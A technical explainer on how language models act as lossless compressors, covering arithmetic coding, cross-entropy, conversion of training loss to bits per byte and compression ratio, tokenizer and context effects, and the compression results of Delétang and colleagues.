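# Language models as lossless compressors: using compression ratio to track what a model learns during training

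## How a language model compresses text without loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits so that the original can be restored exactly. According to information theory, any model that predicts text can serve as the core of a compressor, and better predictions give smaller files. The training loss, which developers try to reduce when they train a language model, is the length of the compressed text in different units. Researchers can therefore follow what a model learns during training by tracking the compression ratio, which is the raw size of a text divided by its compressed size.

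Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of English news articles from 2026 with the common file compressor gzip and with Qwen3, a family of language models released a year earlier. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The articles took 3.03 bits per byte with gzip, 0.80 with the smallest Qwen3 model, and 0.60 with a 14-billion-parameter model. These figures exclude the models themselves, which a recipient would also need.

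### Tokens, predictions and training

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens in turn.

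Those outputs depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times.

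During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can later run the model as it was when the copy was saved. Developers measure progress on held-out text, which they keep out of training. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) explained that someone who knew the test text could build a model that gave it probability 1 and every other text probability 0. This model would get a perfect score but be useless for measuring anything about English. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that even a smaller leak, such as restricting their model to the characters that occurred in the test text, would have made their own score look noticeably better.

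### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of a symbol is the cost in bits of encoding it. If the model gave the symbol probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p. A symbol with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, one with probability 1/1024 costs 10, and a symbol that was certain costs nothing. The logarithm is there because probabilities of successive symbols multiply while the lengths of successive pieces of a message add. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and a model Q, the total is

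L(x) = −log₂ Q(x₁) − log₂ Q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Each term depends on everything before it, so a word that would be expensive on its own can be nearly free in the right sentence.

Suppose now that some process, the source, produces symbols with true probabilities P. The entropy of the source is the average surprisal under those true probabilities:

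H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A source that emits a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an entropy of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits per symbol. In his source coding theorem of 1948, Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, and that codes for long messages can get arbitrarily close to this limit.

Nobody has the true probabilities of English, so a compressor has to work with a model Q that differs from P. The symbols still arrive with probabilities P, but each one costs −log₂ Q(x). The average cost is the cross-entropy, and adding and subtracting log₂ P(x) splits it in two:

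H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model, which is the expected number of extra bits per symbol that the compressor uses because its probabilities are wrong. Murray (2010) proves in *Compressing streams*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, that it is never negative. Because −log₂ is convex, the average of −log₂(Q/P) is at least −log₂ of the average of Q/P. The average of Q/P is 1, and −log₂ 1 is 0. For the source above, a model that mistakenly gives a, b and c the probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 has a cross-entropy of ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits. The entropy of the source is 1.5 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.25 bits.

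Training can reduce the KL divergence but not the entropy, which is a property of the source. If a later checkpoint has a lower cross-entropy than an earlier one on text from the same source, the whole difference is a reduction in the KL divergence, even though nobody knows the entropy itself. A cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the entropy, and Brown and colleagues used it that way. They trained a simple model, which predicted each word from the two words before it, on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of English printed in 1961. The result was 1.75 bits per character, compared with 4.43 for the Unix program compress.

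The loss that developers minimise in training is this cross-entropy, averaged per token and usually measured in a slightly different unit. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) concluded from this, in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, that standard training already optimises language models for maximum compression.

### Arithmetic coding

A token's surprisal is its ideal code length in bits, but most surprisals are not whole numbers, and a file can only contain whole bits. Huffman coding, the method best known from textbooks, gives each symbol its own string of bits, so it uses at least one bit per symbol. A token to which the model gave probability 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.015 bits, but Huffman coding still uses a full bit for it. This happens more often as the model improves. Arithmetic coding avoids the waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

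The encoder starts with the interval [0, 1), which includes 0 but not 1. At each step it divides the current interval into slices, one per possible symbol, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually comes next, and that slice becomes the current interval for the next step. At the end it writes out a binary number in the final interval.

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and the message is "abc". For each of the first two symbols, the model assigns a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For the third, given the preceding "ab", it assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

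| Symbol | Model's probability | Interval afterwards | Width | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | [0, 1) | 1 | |
| a | 1/2 | [0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| b | 1/4 | [1/4, 3/8) | 1/8 | 2 bits |
| c | 1/2 | [5/16, 3/8) | 1/16 | 1 bit |

The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities, 1/16. In binary, 5/16 is 0.0101, and the numbers that begin with 0.0101 exactly fill the interval from 5/16 to 3/8. The code is therefore 0101, and its length of four bits equals the sum of the surprisals, 1 + 2 + 1.

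The encoder can start writing bits before it reaches the end of the text. Once the interval is [0, 1/2), every number in it begins with 0, so the encoder can write the first bit immediately. The second symbol determines the next two bits, 10, and the third determines the last one. Practical programs send each bit as soon as it is certain, then stretch the remaining interval back to full size so that the numbers don't become too small for the computer to represent.

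The decoder repeats the same divisions. It receives 0101, or 5/16, and uses the model to compute probabilities for the first symbol. The number lies in [0, 1/2), the slice for a, so the first symbol is a. The decoder then gives "a" to the model as context and divides [0, 1/2) into [0, 1/4), [1/4, 3/8) and [3/8, 1/2). The number lies in the second slice, so the next symbol is b. With "ab" as context, the decoder divides [1/4, 3/8) according to the model's new probabilities, and 5/16 is at the start of the slice for c. To stop there, the decoder also needs the length of the message or a special symbol that marks the end.

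The same coder works with any language or model. In *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987) encoded the five-symbol message "eaii!" with two sets of probabilities. With a fixed table, the total surprisal is about 14.0 bits. With probabilities equal to the symbol frequencies in the message itself, it falls to about 9.6 bits, entirely because these probabilities fit the message better.

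On real sequences, the final interval seldom lines up with a neat block of binary numbers as it does in the example, so the encoder may need some extra digits to name a number safely inside it. Murray puts this excess at less than 2 bits for the entire file, whatever its length. Computers also round the interval's endpoints, and Witten and colleagues measured the resulting increase in size at around 0.0001 bits per symbol. Ending a message and filling its last byte added at most 9 bits to their program's output. The compressed size is therefore practically equal to the sum of the surprisals. A researcher who only wants to know how well a checkpoint compresses text can add up the surprisals without building the compressed file.

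### Why both ends need the same predictions

Recovering the text requires both the compressed file and the model that encoded it. The decoder can find the right slices only if it divides the interval exactly where the encoder did, so the model has to produce the same probabilities to the last digit. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) lists what has to be identical at both ends: the model, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, any restriction on the vocabulary, the rule for how much earlier text the model receives, and the settings of the arithmetic coder.

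Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* had already described the requirement, using people instead of machines. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon replaced each correct guess with a dash and wrote out only the letters the subject had missed. This shortened record contains all the information in the original, provided that the reader has an "identical twin" of the subject, who would make the same guesses at the same points. The twin works through the record, guessing the letter at each dash and copying the others.

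Two machines running the same language model may not compute exactly the same probabilities. Their graphics chips may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. Even a tiny shift in one boundary can put the encoded number into a neighbouring slice. The decoder then outputs a wrong token, that token becomes part of the context, and the rest of the message is lost. Adler and Tang (2026) tested this in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, using the language model Llama 3.1 on two MacBook Pro laptops with different Apple chips. They encoded 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop and decoded them on the other. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly.

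To fix this, they make both machines round their probabilities to coarse steps, with an occasional helper signal when the encoder's value is so near the edge of a step that the two machines might round differently. At a sufficiently tolerant setting, every file decoded, but the compressed size of a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 7.8% of the raw size to 24.9%. This doesn't affect a measurement that only sums surprisals, because it requires no decoding.

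### Why no compressor shortens every file

Compression works because some texts are more likely than others. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, gives the standard argument that no compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so a compressor that shortened every n-bit file would have to give two of them the same output, and the decoder could not recover both. Most files can barely be compressed, and fewer than 0.4% can be shortened by one byte. Any compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others, but it can limit the increase to one bit by using that bit to mark files stored unchanged.

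The same conclusion follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A model can give more probability to English sentences only by giving less to other strings, which raises their surprisal. A good compression ratio therefore applies only to a particular kind of data. Progress in compression has to come from better models because, according to Mahoney, efficient and optimal coding methods already exist. Mahoney adds that no algorithm can find the best model for arbitrary data or even determine whether a given string will compress further.

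### Turning a compressor into a predictor

The equivalence also runs the other way. A short code is an implicit statement that a string was likely, so any compressor defines probabilities through the lengths of its output. Delétang and colleagues spell out the rule. If ℓ(x) is the compressed length of a text x in bits, and ℓ(xb) is the length after adding a symbol b, then the compressor gives b the probability

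2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb)).

If adding "e" to a text makes the compressed output 3 bits longer and adding "z" makes it 9 bits longer, their probabilities are 1/8 and 1/512. In practice, one computes this for every possible next symbol and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works even for gzip, which has no explicit table of probabilities and saves space mostly by pointing back to earlier strings.

One can also generate data from such probabilities by repeatedly choosing a next symbol and appending it. Delétang and colleagues used gzip and the language model Chinchilla 70B to complete photographs this way, generating the last 250 pixels of each row from the first 250. Neither result was coherent, and gzip's was much noisier. Gzip did badly partly because it saves space on repeated strings several bytes long, which a procedure that looks only one byte ahead misses. The equivalence between code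 lengths and probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that a decent compressor will write or draw well.

### From Shannon to language models

Shannon's 1948 work included statistical models of English built from the frequencies of letters and short letter groups. From his guessing experiments in 1951, he estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter when the reader has up to 100 preceding letters. There was then no practical way to turn such predictions into files of the corresponding size. Witten and colleagues trace the basic idea of arithmetic coding to Peter Elias in the early 1960s, and the first practical versions to Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco in 1976. In 1987 they found that many people still believed nothing could improve on Huffman coding, and they printed a complete C program to show otherwise.

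Because arithmetic coding accepts probabilities from any source, a better predictor can be used without changing the coder. In the mid-1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil used neural networks to predict text for compression. They trained the networks beforehand on separate files, and the sender and receiver shared the trained parameters. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set up the Hutter Prize for compressing human knowledge, which uses an extract from the English Wikipedia as its text. The first billion bytes of the snapshot it came from, known as enwik9, have since become a common test for compressors.

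Unlike Schmidhuber and Heil's compressor, Fabrice Bellard's NNCP (2019) trained its network on the file it was compressing. *Llamazip* (2025) still lists it as the best performer on the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking. Researchers began using ready-made language models in 2023, when LLMZip, a compressor built on Meta's LLaMA-7B, appeared at about the same time as the study by Delétang and colleagues. Speed remains the main obstacle to everyday use, because the model has to run for every token during both compression and decompression. Adams and colleagues reached 181 kilobytes per second at a compression ratio of 7.17, using a small model with half a billion parameters on a data-centre graphics chip.

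## Converting training loss into a compression ratio

Training software usually reports the loss in nats per token because it uses natural logarithms. Converting this loss into a compression ratio also requires the average number of bytes of text per token. If a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on a text with 4.5 bytes per token, dividing the loss by ln 2 gives about 2.89 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.5 gives about 0.64 bits per byte. Each byte of the original text takes 8 bits, so the compressed text is about 8% of the original size, not counting the size of the model.

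| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 2.0 ÷ ln 2 | 2.885 |
| Bits per byte | 2.885 ÷ 4.5 | 0.641 |
| Compression rate | 0.641 ÷ 8 | 8.0% |
| Compression ratio | 8 ÷ 0.641 | about 12.5 |

The first step divides by ln 2, or 0.693, because one nat is 1.443 bits. The last two steps use the fact that a byte of uncompressed text takes 8 bits. With L for the loss in nats per token and b for the number of bytes per token, the whole conversion is

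compression ratio = 8 · b · ln 2 / L.

The value of b has to be measured on the same text as the loss. A tokenizer that averages 4.5 bytes per token on English prose may average much less on program code or other languages. At 3 bytes per token, a loss of 2.0 nats is 0.96 bits per byte, and the ratio is only 8.3.

### Bits per byte in current practice

Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers now mostly report bits per byte and leave out the last two steps. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the formula above to 18,523 held-out documents, a validation set from the training of the open language model OLMo 3. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, use the same unit to compare tokenizers. They point out that perplexity, an older measure equal to e raised to the loss in nats per token, is biased against tokenizers that split a text into fewer tokens.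 If two models each need 1,000 bits for the same passage, but the first splits it into 250 tokens and the second into 200, they average 4 and 5 bits per token. The second model therefore has the higher perplexity, although both compressed files are the same size.

Some studies divide by characters instead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public language models in bits per character. For plain English this is almost the same as bits per byte, because the standard text encoding, UTF-8, stores an unaccented letter in one byte. It stores most Chinese characters in three, so 1.2 bits per character in Chinese is roughly 0.4 bits per byte. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, several published results on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of enwik9, are labeled "bits per character"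 but are in bits per byte.

### What the ratio is measured against

The ratio of 12.5 is relative to raw bytes, but the baseline could also be a list of fixed-length token numbers. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, each number takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a loss of 2.885 bits per token gives a ratio of only 5.4.

The tokenizer accounts for the difference. A token with 4.5 bytes of text takes 36 bits. Replacing the text with the token's number in the vocabulary reduces this to 15.6 bits, a factor of 2.3. The model's predictions then reduce it by a further factor of 5.4, for a total compression ratio of 2.3 × 5.4 = 12.5.

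Delétang and colleagues measure against raw bytes, so readers can compare their figures with those of gzip and other file compressors. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the vocabulary size as their baseline in *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, a study of which choice of training examples makes a model learn fastest. They calculate one ratio for a whole training run by dividing T · log |V| by the sum of the losses, where T is the number of training steps and |V| is the vocabulary size. An untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so its ratio on this scale is about 1. Measured against raw bytes, the untrained model in the example above would already have a ratio of 2.3. Huang and colleagues need no baseline, because they only compare models with one another.

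Another option is to compare the model with a table of how often each token occurs. This gives the unigram-normalised loss, which some researchers have used to choose a vocabulary size. One study supported this measure by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo took the 56 data points from that study's chart and found that the correlation came from mixing models of very different sizes. When they subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary also differed between the two measures at every model size.

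The choice of baseline matters mainly when comparing ratios from different papers. Within a single training run, if the tokenizer and test text stay the same, switching the baseline from raw bytes to the vocabulary only divides the whole curve by a constant.

### The shape of a ratio curve

The compression rate is proportional to the loss, so the two curves have the same shape. The compression ratio is proportional to the reciprocal of the loss, and its curve can give a different impression of the same run. With 4.5 bytes per token:

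| Loss (nats per token) | Compression rate | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 16.0% | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 8.3 |
| 2.4 | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| 2.0 | 8.0% | 12.5 |

The loss falls by 1.0, then 0.6, then 0.4, while the ratio rises by about 2.1 each time. If these were checkpoints at equal intervals, the loss curve would flatten while the ratio curve stayed straight. The same fall in loss raises the ratio more late in training. For example, going from 4.0 to 3.9 adds 0.16 to the ratio, and going from 2.1 to 2.0 adds 0.59. So an upward bend in a ratio curve is not evidence that learning has sped up. Plotting both curves on a logarithmic vertical axis avoids this problem because they become mirror images.

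Averaging compression ratios can mislead too. If a model compresses one file by a factor of 4 and another of the same size by a factor of 20, the average ratio is 12. But the compressed files take up 25% and 5% of their original sizes, or 15% of their combined size, so the combined ratio is about 6.7. It is safer to add up the original sizes and the compressed sizes separately, then divide the first total by the second.

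The compression ratio adds no information to the loss on a given text, but it is useful in practice. It uses bytes, which are more familiar than tokens, and it allows comparison with ordinary compressors and between tokenizers. It also draws attention to what else a recipient would need to decompress the text. OpenAI took this into account in Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best small language model. According to *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), entries were scored by bits per byte on unseen text, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight data-centre chips. The training code and compressed model together had to fit into 16 megabytes, so contestants could not lower their score simply by submitting a bigger model.

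### How the tokenizer changes the figure

A model's loss per byte still depends on its tokenizer. A larger vocabulary cuts a text into fewer tokens, but each token is harder to predict because there are more alternatives. Delétang and colleagues expected the two effects to cancel in theory, since tokenization loses no information. To test this, they trained Transformers on enwik8 and measured how well the models compressed enwik9. Some models read single bytes, and others used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the compression rates for models with 200,000, 6.4 million and 38 million parameters.

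| Tokenizer | 200K | 6.4M | 38M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 22.9% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| BPE, 1,000 tokens | 25.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| BPE, 5,000 tokens | 23.1% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| BPE, 20,000 tokens | 19.3% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

The largest vocabulary helped the smallest model and hurt the other two. For the 38-million-parameter model, going from single bytes to 20,000 tokens lowered the compression ratio from 15.6 to 11.1. Longer tokens let more text fit into the model's context, but they make each prediction harder. These results are best compared only with one another, because the paper's main comparison gives a compression rate of 30.9% for a 200,000-parameter Transformer that also read single bytes of enwik9.

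The tokenizer affects the compression ratio even when the model has learned nothing. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the bits per byte of untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model uses log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits for each token, so the text affects the result only through the number of tokens per byte. The result is exactly 8 bits per byte when each token is a single byte. On English web text with BPE, it falls to 3.24 at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, then rises to 3.93 at about a million. An untrained model can therefore reach a compression ratio of almost 2.5.

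This happens because BPE learns its vocabulary from text. Common strings become single tokens, so even equal probabilities for all tokens make ordinary English more likely than random bytes. An untrained model's bits per byte depend on how the vocabulary is built as well as its size. With 200,000 tokens, standard BPE and SuperBPE, a variant whose tokens can span several words, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. The value also varies by language, and the lowest for untrained models is 1.83 bits per byte in Russian and 2.58 in Hindi. UTF-8 uses two or three bytes for each letter in these scripts, which makes the raw text easy to shorten.

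Many papers nevertheless describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote examples from 2020 to 2026, including the evaluation code of Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project. They accept that bits per byte correctly measures how well a tokenizer and a model together compress text, but they object to treating the result as a property of the model alone.

They also prove that no other measure would solve the problem completely. Ideally, a measure would give its best score only to the true probabilities of the text, give equal scores to equal predictions, and give all untrained models the same score. But untrained models with different tokenizers assign different probabilities to the same text, so a measure with the first two properties cannot give them all the same score. Researchers could subtract the score each model had before training to show how far it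 has moved from its starting point, but then two models that make identical predictions might get different scores.

The tokenizer stays the same across checkpoints of one run, so any change in bits per byte on a fixed text comes from the model. Comparing separate runs requires more care, especially if a tokenizer rewrites the text first. One Parameter Golf contestant replaced capital letters with special tokens that recorded the capitalisation. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* notes that this entry kept a separate count of the original bytes for its score. Dividing by the length of the rewritten text would have given a different number.

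### Context length and chunks

A model predicts a token better when it has more of the preceding text. If a program cuts a long text into separate windows, the first tokens in each window have almost no context and take more bits to encode. In Parameter Golf, mattqlf's *Record* lowered the baseline score of 1.22 bits per byte to 1.19 by changing only the evaluation. It moved a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time, so each newly scored token had at least 960 tokens of context once the window was full. This sliding window is a legitimate way to compress, since a decoder would have the same earlier text, but the model has to process about sixteen times as many windows. If a lab switched to this method halfway through a training run, its compression curve would jump even though the model had learned nothing new.

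Huang and colleagues limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context and used a sliding window. They wanted the compression test to match their benchmark questions, which are short, so that models with long contexts would not gain an advantage. Conditions still differ between models, because 1,900 tokens cover 6,650 bytes of text at 3.5 bytes per token and 8,550 bytes at 4.5.

Ordinary compressors also depend on earlier text. Delétang and colleagues split their data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately, because a sliding window would have made the already slow language models far slower. They also ran the ordinary compressors on the unsplit files. On enwik9, chunking raised the compression rate from 32.3% to 48.1% for gzip and from 23.0% to 50.0% for LZMA2, the method in the 7-Zip program. Chunking hurt LZMA2 more because gzip can only point back to strings up to 32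 kilobytes earlier, while LZMA2 has practically no limit.

On small patches from photographs, however, chunking slightly improved gzip's rate, from 70.7% to 68.6%, probably because neighbouring patches had little in common. The factor by which a language model beats gzip therefore depends on whether gzip had access to the whole file. Comparing chunked rates puts both methods under the same restriction, but someone using gzip would get the unsplit rate.

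### The choice of text

The same model can have very different compression ratios on different texts. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski et al., 2023) reports that a small version of GPT-2 needed 0.94 bits per character on news articles, 1.11 on Wikipedia and 1.96 on Twitter posts. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, needed 3.5 times as many bits per character for Twitter posts (1.79) as for Python code (0.51).

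A compression ratio reflects both how predictable the text is and what the model saw in training, and a single ratio cannot separate the two. Huang and colleagues therefore chose text to match each ability they wanted to study. They used web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They chose the newest material available so that the models were less likely to have trained on it.

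Huang and colleagues also concentrated on base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on questions and answers. Huang and colleagues argue that the resulting model no longer predicts arbitrary text and so stops being a general-purpose compressor. If its compression ratio on web pages gets worse during this further training, the model has not necessarily lost abilities.

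### Why one tokenization gives an upper bound

Most strings can be divided into tokens in several ways. In an example from Chirkova and colleagues, the vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, so the string "cab" could be the single token cab, ca followed by b, c followed by ab, or three separate letters. A tokenizer always picks the same division, but the model assigns some probability to each, and its total probability for "cab" is the sum of those probabilities.

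Standard evaluation counts only the probability of the token sequence the tokenizer produces, leaving out other sequences that spell the same text. If the tokenizer's sequence has a probability of 0.0100 and the others add up to 0.0004, the measured code length is −log₂ 0.0100, or 6.64 bits, while the code length based on the text's full probability is −log₂ 0.0104, or 6.59 bits. Leaving out the other sequences can only lower the probability and increase the code length, so the usual figure is an upper bound on the code length based on the full probability. A compressor that encodes the tokenizer's sequence still uses 6.64 bits.

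The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that calculating the exact sum is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) explains that adding up only some of the tokenizations still gives a lower bound on the full sum, which gets tighter with each one added. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling 30 tokenizations of each passage, and found that the standard figure was usually less than 0.5% too high. For GPT-2, the excess was 0.3% on news, 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcripts of speeches. It tended to be larger for texts with long, complex words.

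These errors are small compared with most differences between models, but they could affect a comparison between two late checkpoints that are less than 1% apart. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to recover the lost bits, which is to exclude every token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce and rescale the remaining probabilities. This saves −log₂ Z bits per text, where Z is the share of probability that the model gave to sequences the tokenizer can produce. If Z is 0.9, the saving is 0.15 bits.

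For an untrained model, Z is tiny on texts of any length, because nearly all random token sequences are ones the tokenizer would never produce. Some of the early fall in loss therefore comes from the model learning how the tokenizer divides words rather than learning about the language.

### Other uses of the term

"Compression ratio" and "compression rate" have several other meanings in research on language models. In work on tokenizers, they often mean the number of bytes per token, which is 4.5 in the example above. Yavuz and colleagues use the plainer name "bytes per token". This number measures how compactly the tokenizer represents a text and can be calculated without a language model. A tokenizer with a higher value reduces the compute needed to train on each byte, but the final bits per byte may be better or worse.

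Compression ratio can also describe a training dataset. In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the size of a dataset by its size after compression with an ordinary program such as ZIP. A high ratio means the data is repetitive. They found that models tended to perform worse when trained on data with a higher ratio, and they developed a method that selects examples to keep the ratio low. When a language model is the compressor, by contrast, a higher ratio on held-out text means better predictions.

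Finally, engineers compress the models themselves, mostly by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 gives a ratio of 4, regardless of how well the model compresses text. Ordinary compressors achieve much less: Delétang and colleagues reduced the 16-bit parameters of a 38-million-parameter Transformer to 92.2% of their size with gzip and 89.1% with LZMA2. Parameter Golf involved both kinds of compression. The entry by mattqlf stored its parameters in 8 bits each and compressed them further to stay under the 16-megabyte limit, while its score of 1.19 bits per byte measured how well the model compressed text.

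## What Delétang and colleagues measured

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress text, photographs and speech. Their largest model, Chinchilla 70B, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its raw size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. It also beat gzip on photographs and speech, although it was trained on text. These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it brings the total to 140 times the size of the original text.

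### The data and the compressors

Delétang and colleagues used three datasets of one gigabyte each. The text was enwik9, an extract from Wikipedia. For images, they cut 488,821 patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and converted them to greyscale so that each pixel took one byte. They took the audio from LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobook recordings, and reduced each sound sample from two bytes to one. They also tested random bytes, which no method should be able to compress.

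All the models compressed offline, meaning their parameters stayed fixed while they processed the test data. Delétang and colleagues trained three small models on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. These were Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 200,000, 800,000 and 3.2 million parameters. The large models were three versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, already trained on web pages, code and books. The appendix describes the same procedure for Meta's Llama 2. The researchers compared the models with gzip, LZMA2 and two specialized lossless formats, PNG for images and FLAC for audio.

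Language models read characters, so Delétang and colleagues had to convert the pixels and sound samples to text. A byte has 256 possible values, but the basic character set, ASCII, has only 128. They therefore halved each value, dropped the remainder, and stored the dropped bit uncompressed at the end of the file. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 131 became 65, the code for the letter A, with a remainder of 1. Because one bit of every eight stayed uncompressed, no language model could compress images or speech below 12.5% of their raw size under this scheme.

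The large models also supplied probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Delétang and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and judged that this recovered almost the whole distribution. A working compressor would also need a way to encode the occasional token outside the top 100.

### The main results

The table gives compression rates in percent, so lower is better. The language models compressed the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. The ordinary compressors appear twice, once for the whole file and once for the same chunks. The last column adds the size of the model to the size of the compressed text.

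| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random | Text, model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG, whole file | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, whole file | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| gzip, chunks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 | 48.1 |
| LZMA2, chunks | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
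| PNG, chunks | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 | 80.6 |
| FLAC, chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 | 88.9 |
| Transformer 200K | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 | 30.9 |
| Transformer 800K | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 200.1 | 21.9 |
| Transformer 3.2M | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

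On text, even the 800,000-parameter Transformer compressed slightly better than LZMA2 did when given the whole file. On speech, all three Chinchilla models compressed better than every ordinary compressor. On images, Chinchilla 70B and 7B also did better than every ordinary compressor, but Chinchilla 1B did worse than PNG, LZMA2 with the whole file, and FLAC, an audio format.

The small Transformers made images and speech larger. Of the three, the 3.2-million-parameter model was the best on text and the worst on everything else. Its rate on images was 215.8%, or about 17 bits for each 8-bit pixel. A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score 100%, so the Transformer's predictions were much worse than uniform guessing. It had been trained on Wikipedia and gave very low probabilities to data that didn't look like Wikipedia text.

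The test images were small greyscale patches strung together, and the audio was speech reduced to 8 bits per sample, so PNG and FLAC were not working under their usual conditions. LZMA2, a general-purpose method, did slightly better than PNG on the images, which suggests that PNG's image-specific methods had little chance to help in this setup. The results are good evidence that large language models can find patterns in unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence that they beat the best image and audio compressors.

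Chinchilla's compression rate on text improves with model size, from 11.3% to 10.2% to 8.3%. These rates come from three finished models. Delétang and colleagues did not measure checkpoints of a large model, so their study does not include a curve of compression ratio against training steps.

### Figures that disagree

According to the study's abstract, Chinchilla 70B compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, but the table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 still has the lower figures in its abstract, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both gaps are exactly 4.6 percentage points. The model's predictions are unlikely to produce the same gap on two such different kinds of data, so a fixed overhead counted in one place and not the other is a more likely explanation. The dropped bit alone cannot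 be that overhead, because it accounts for 12.5 points. On either pair of figures, Chinchilla compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

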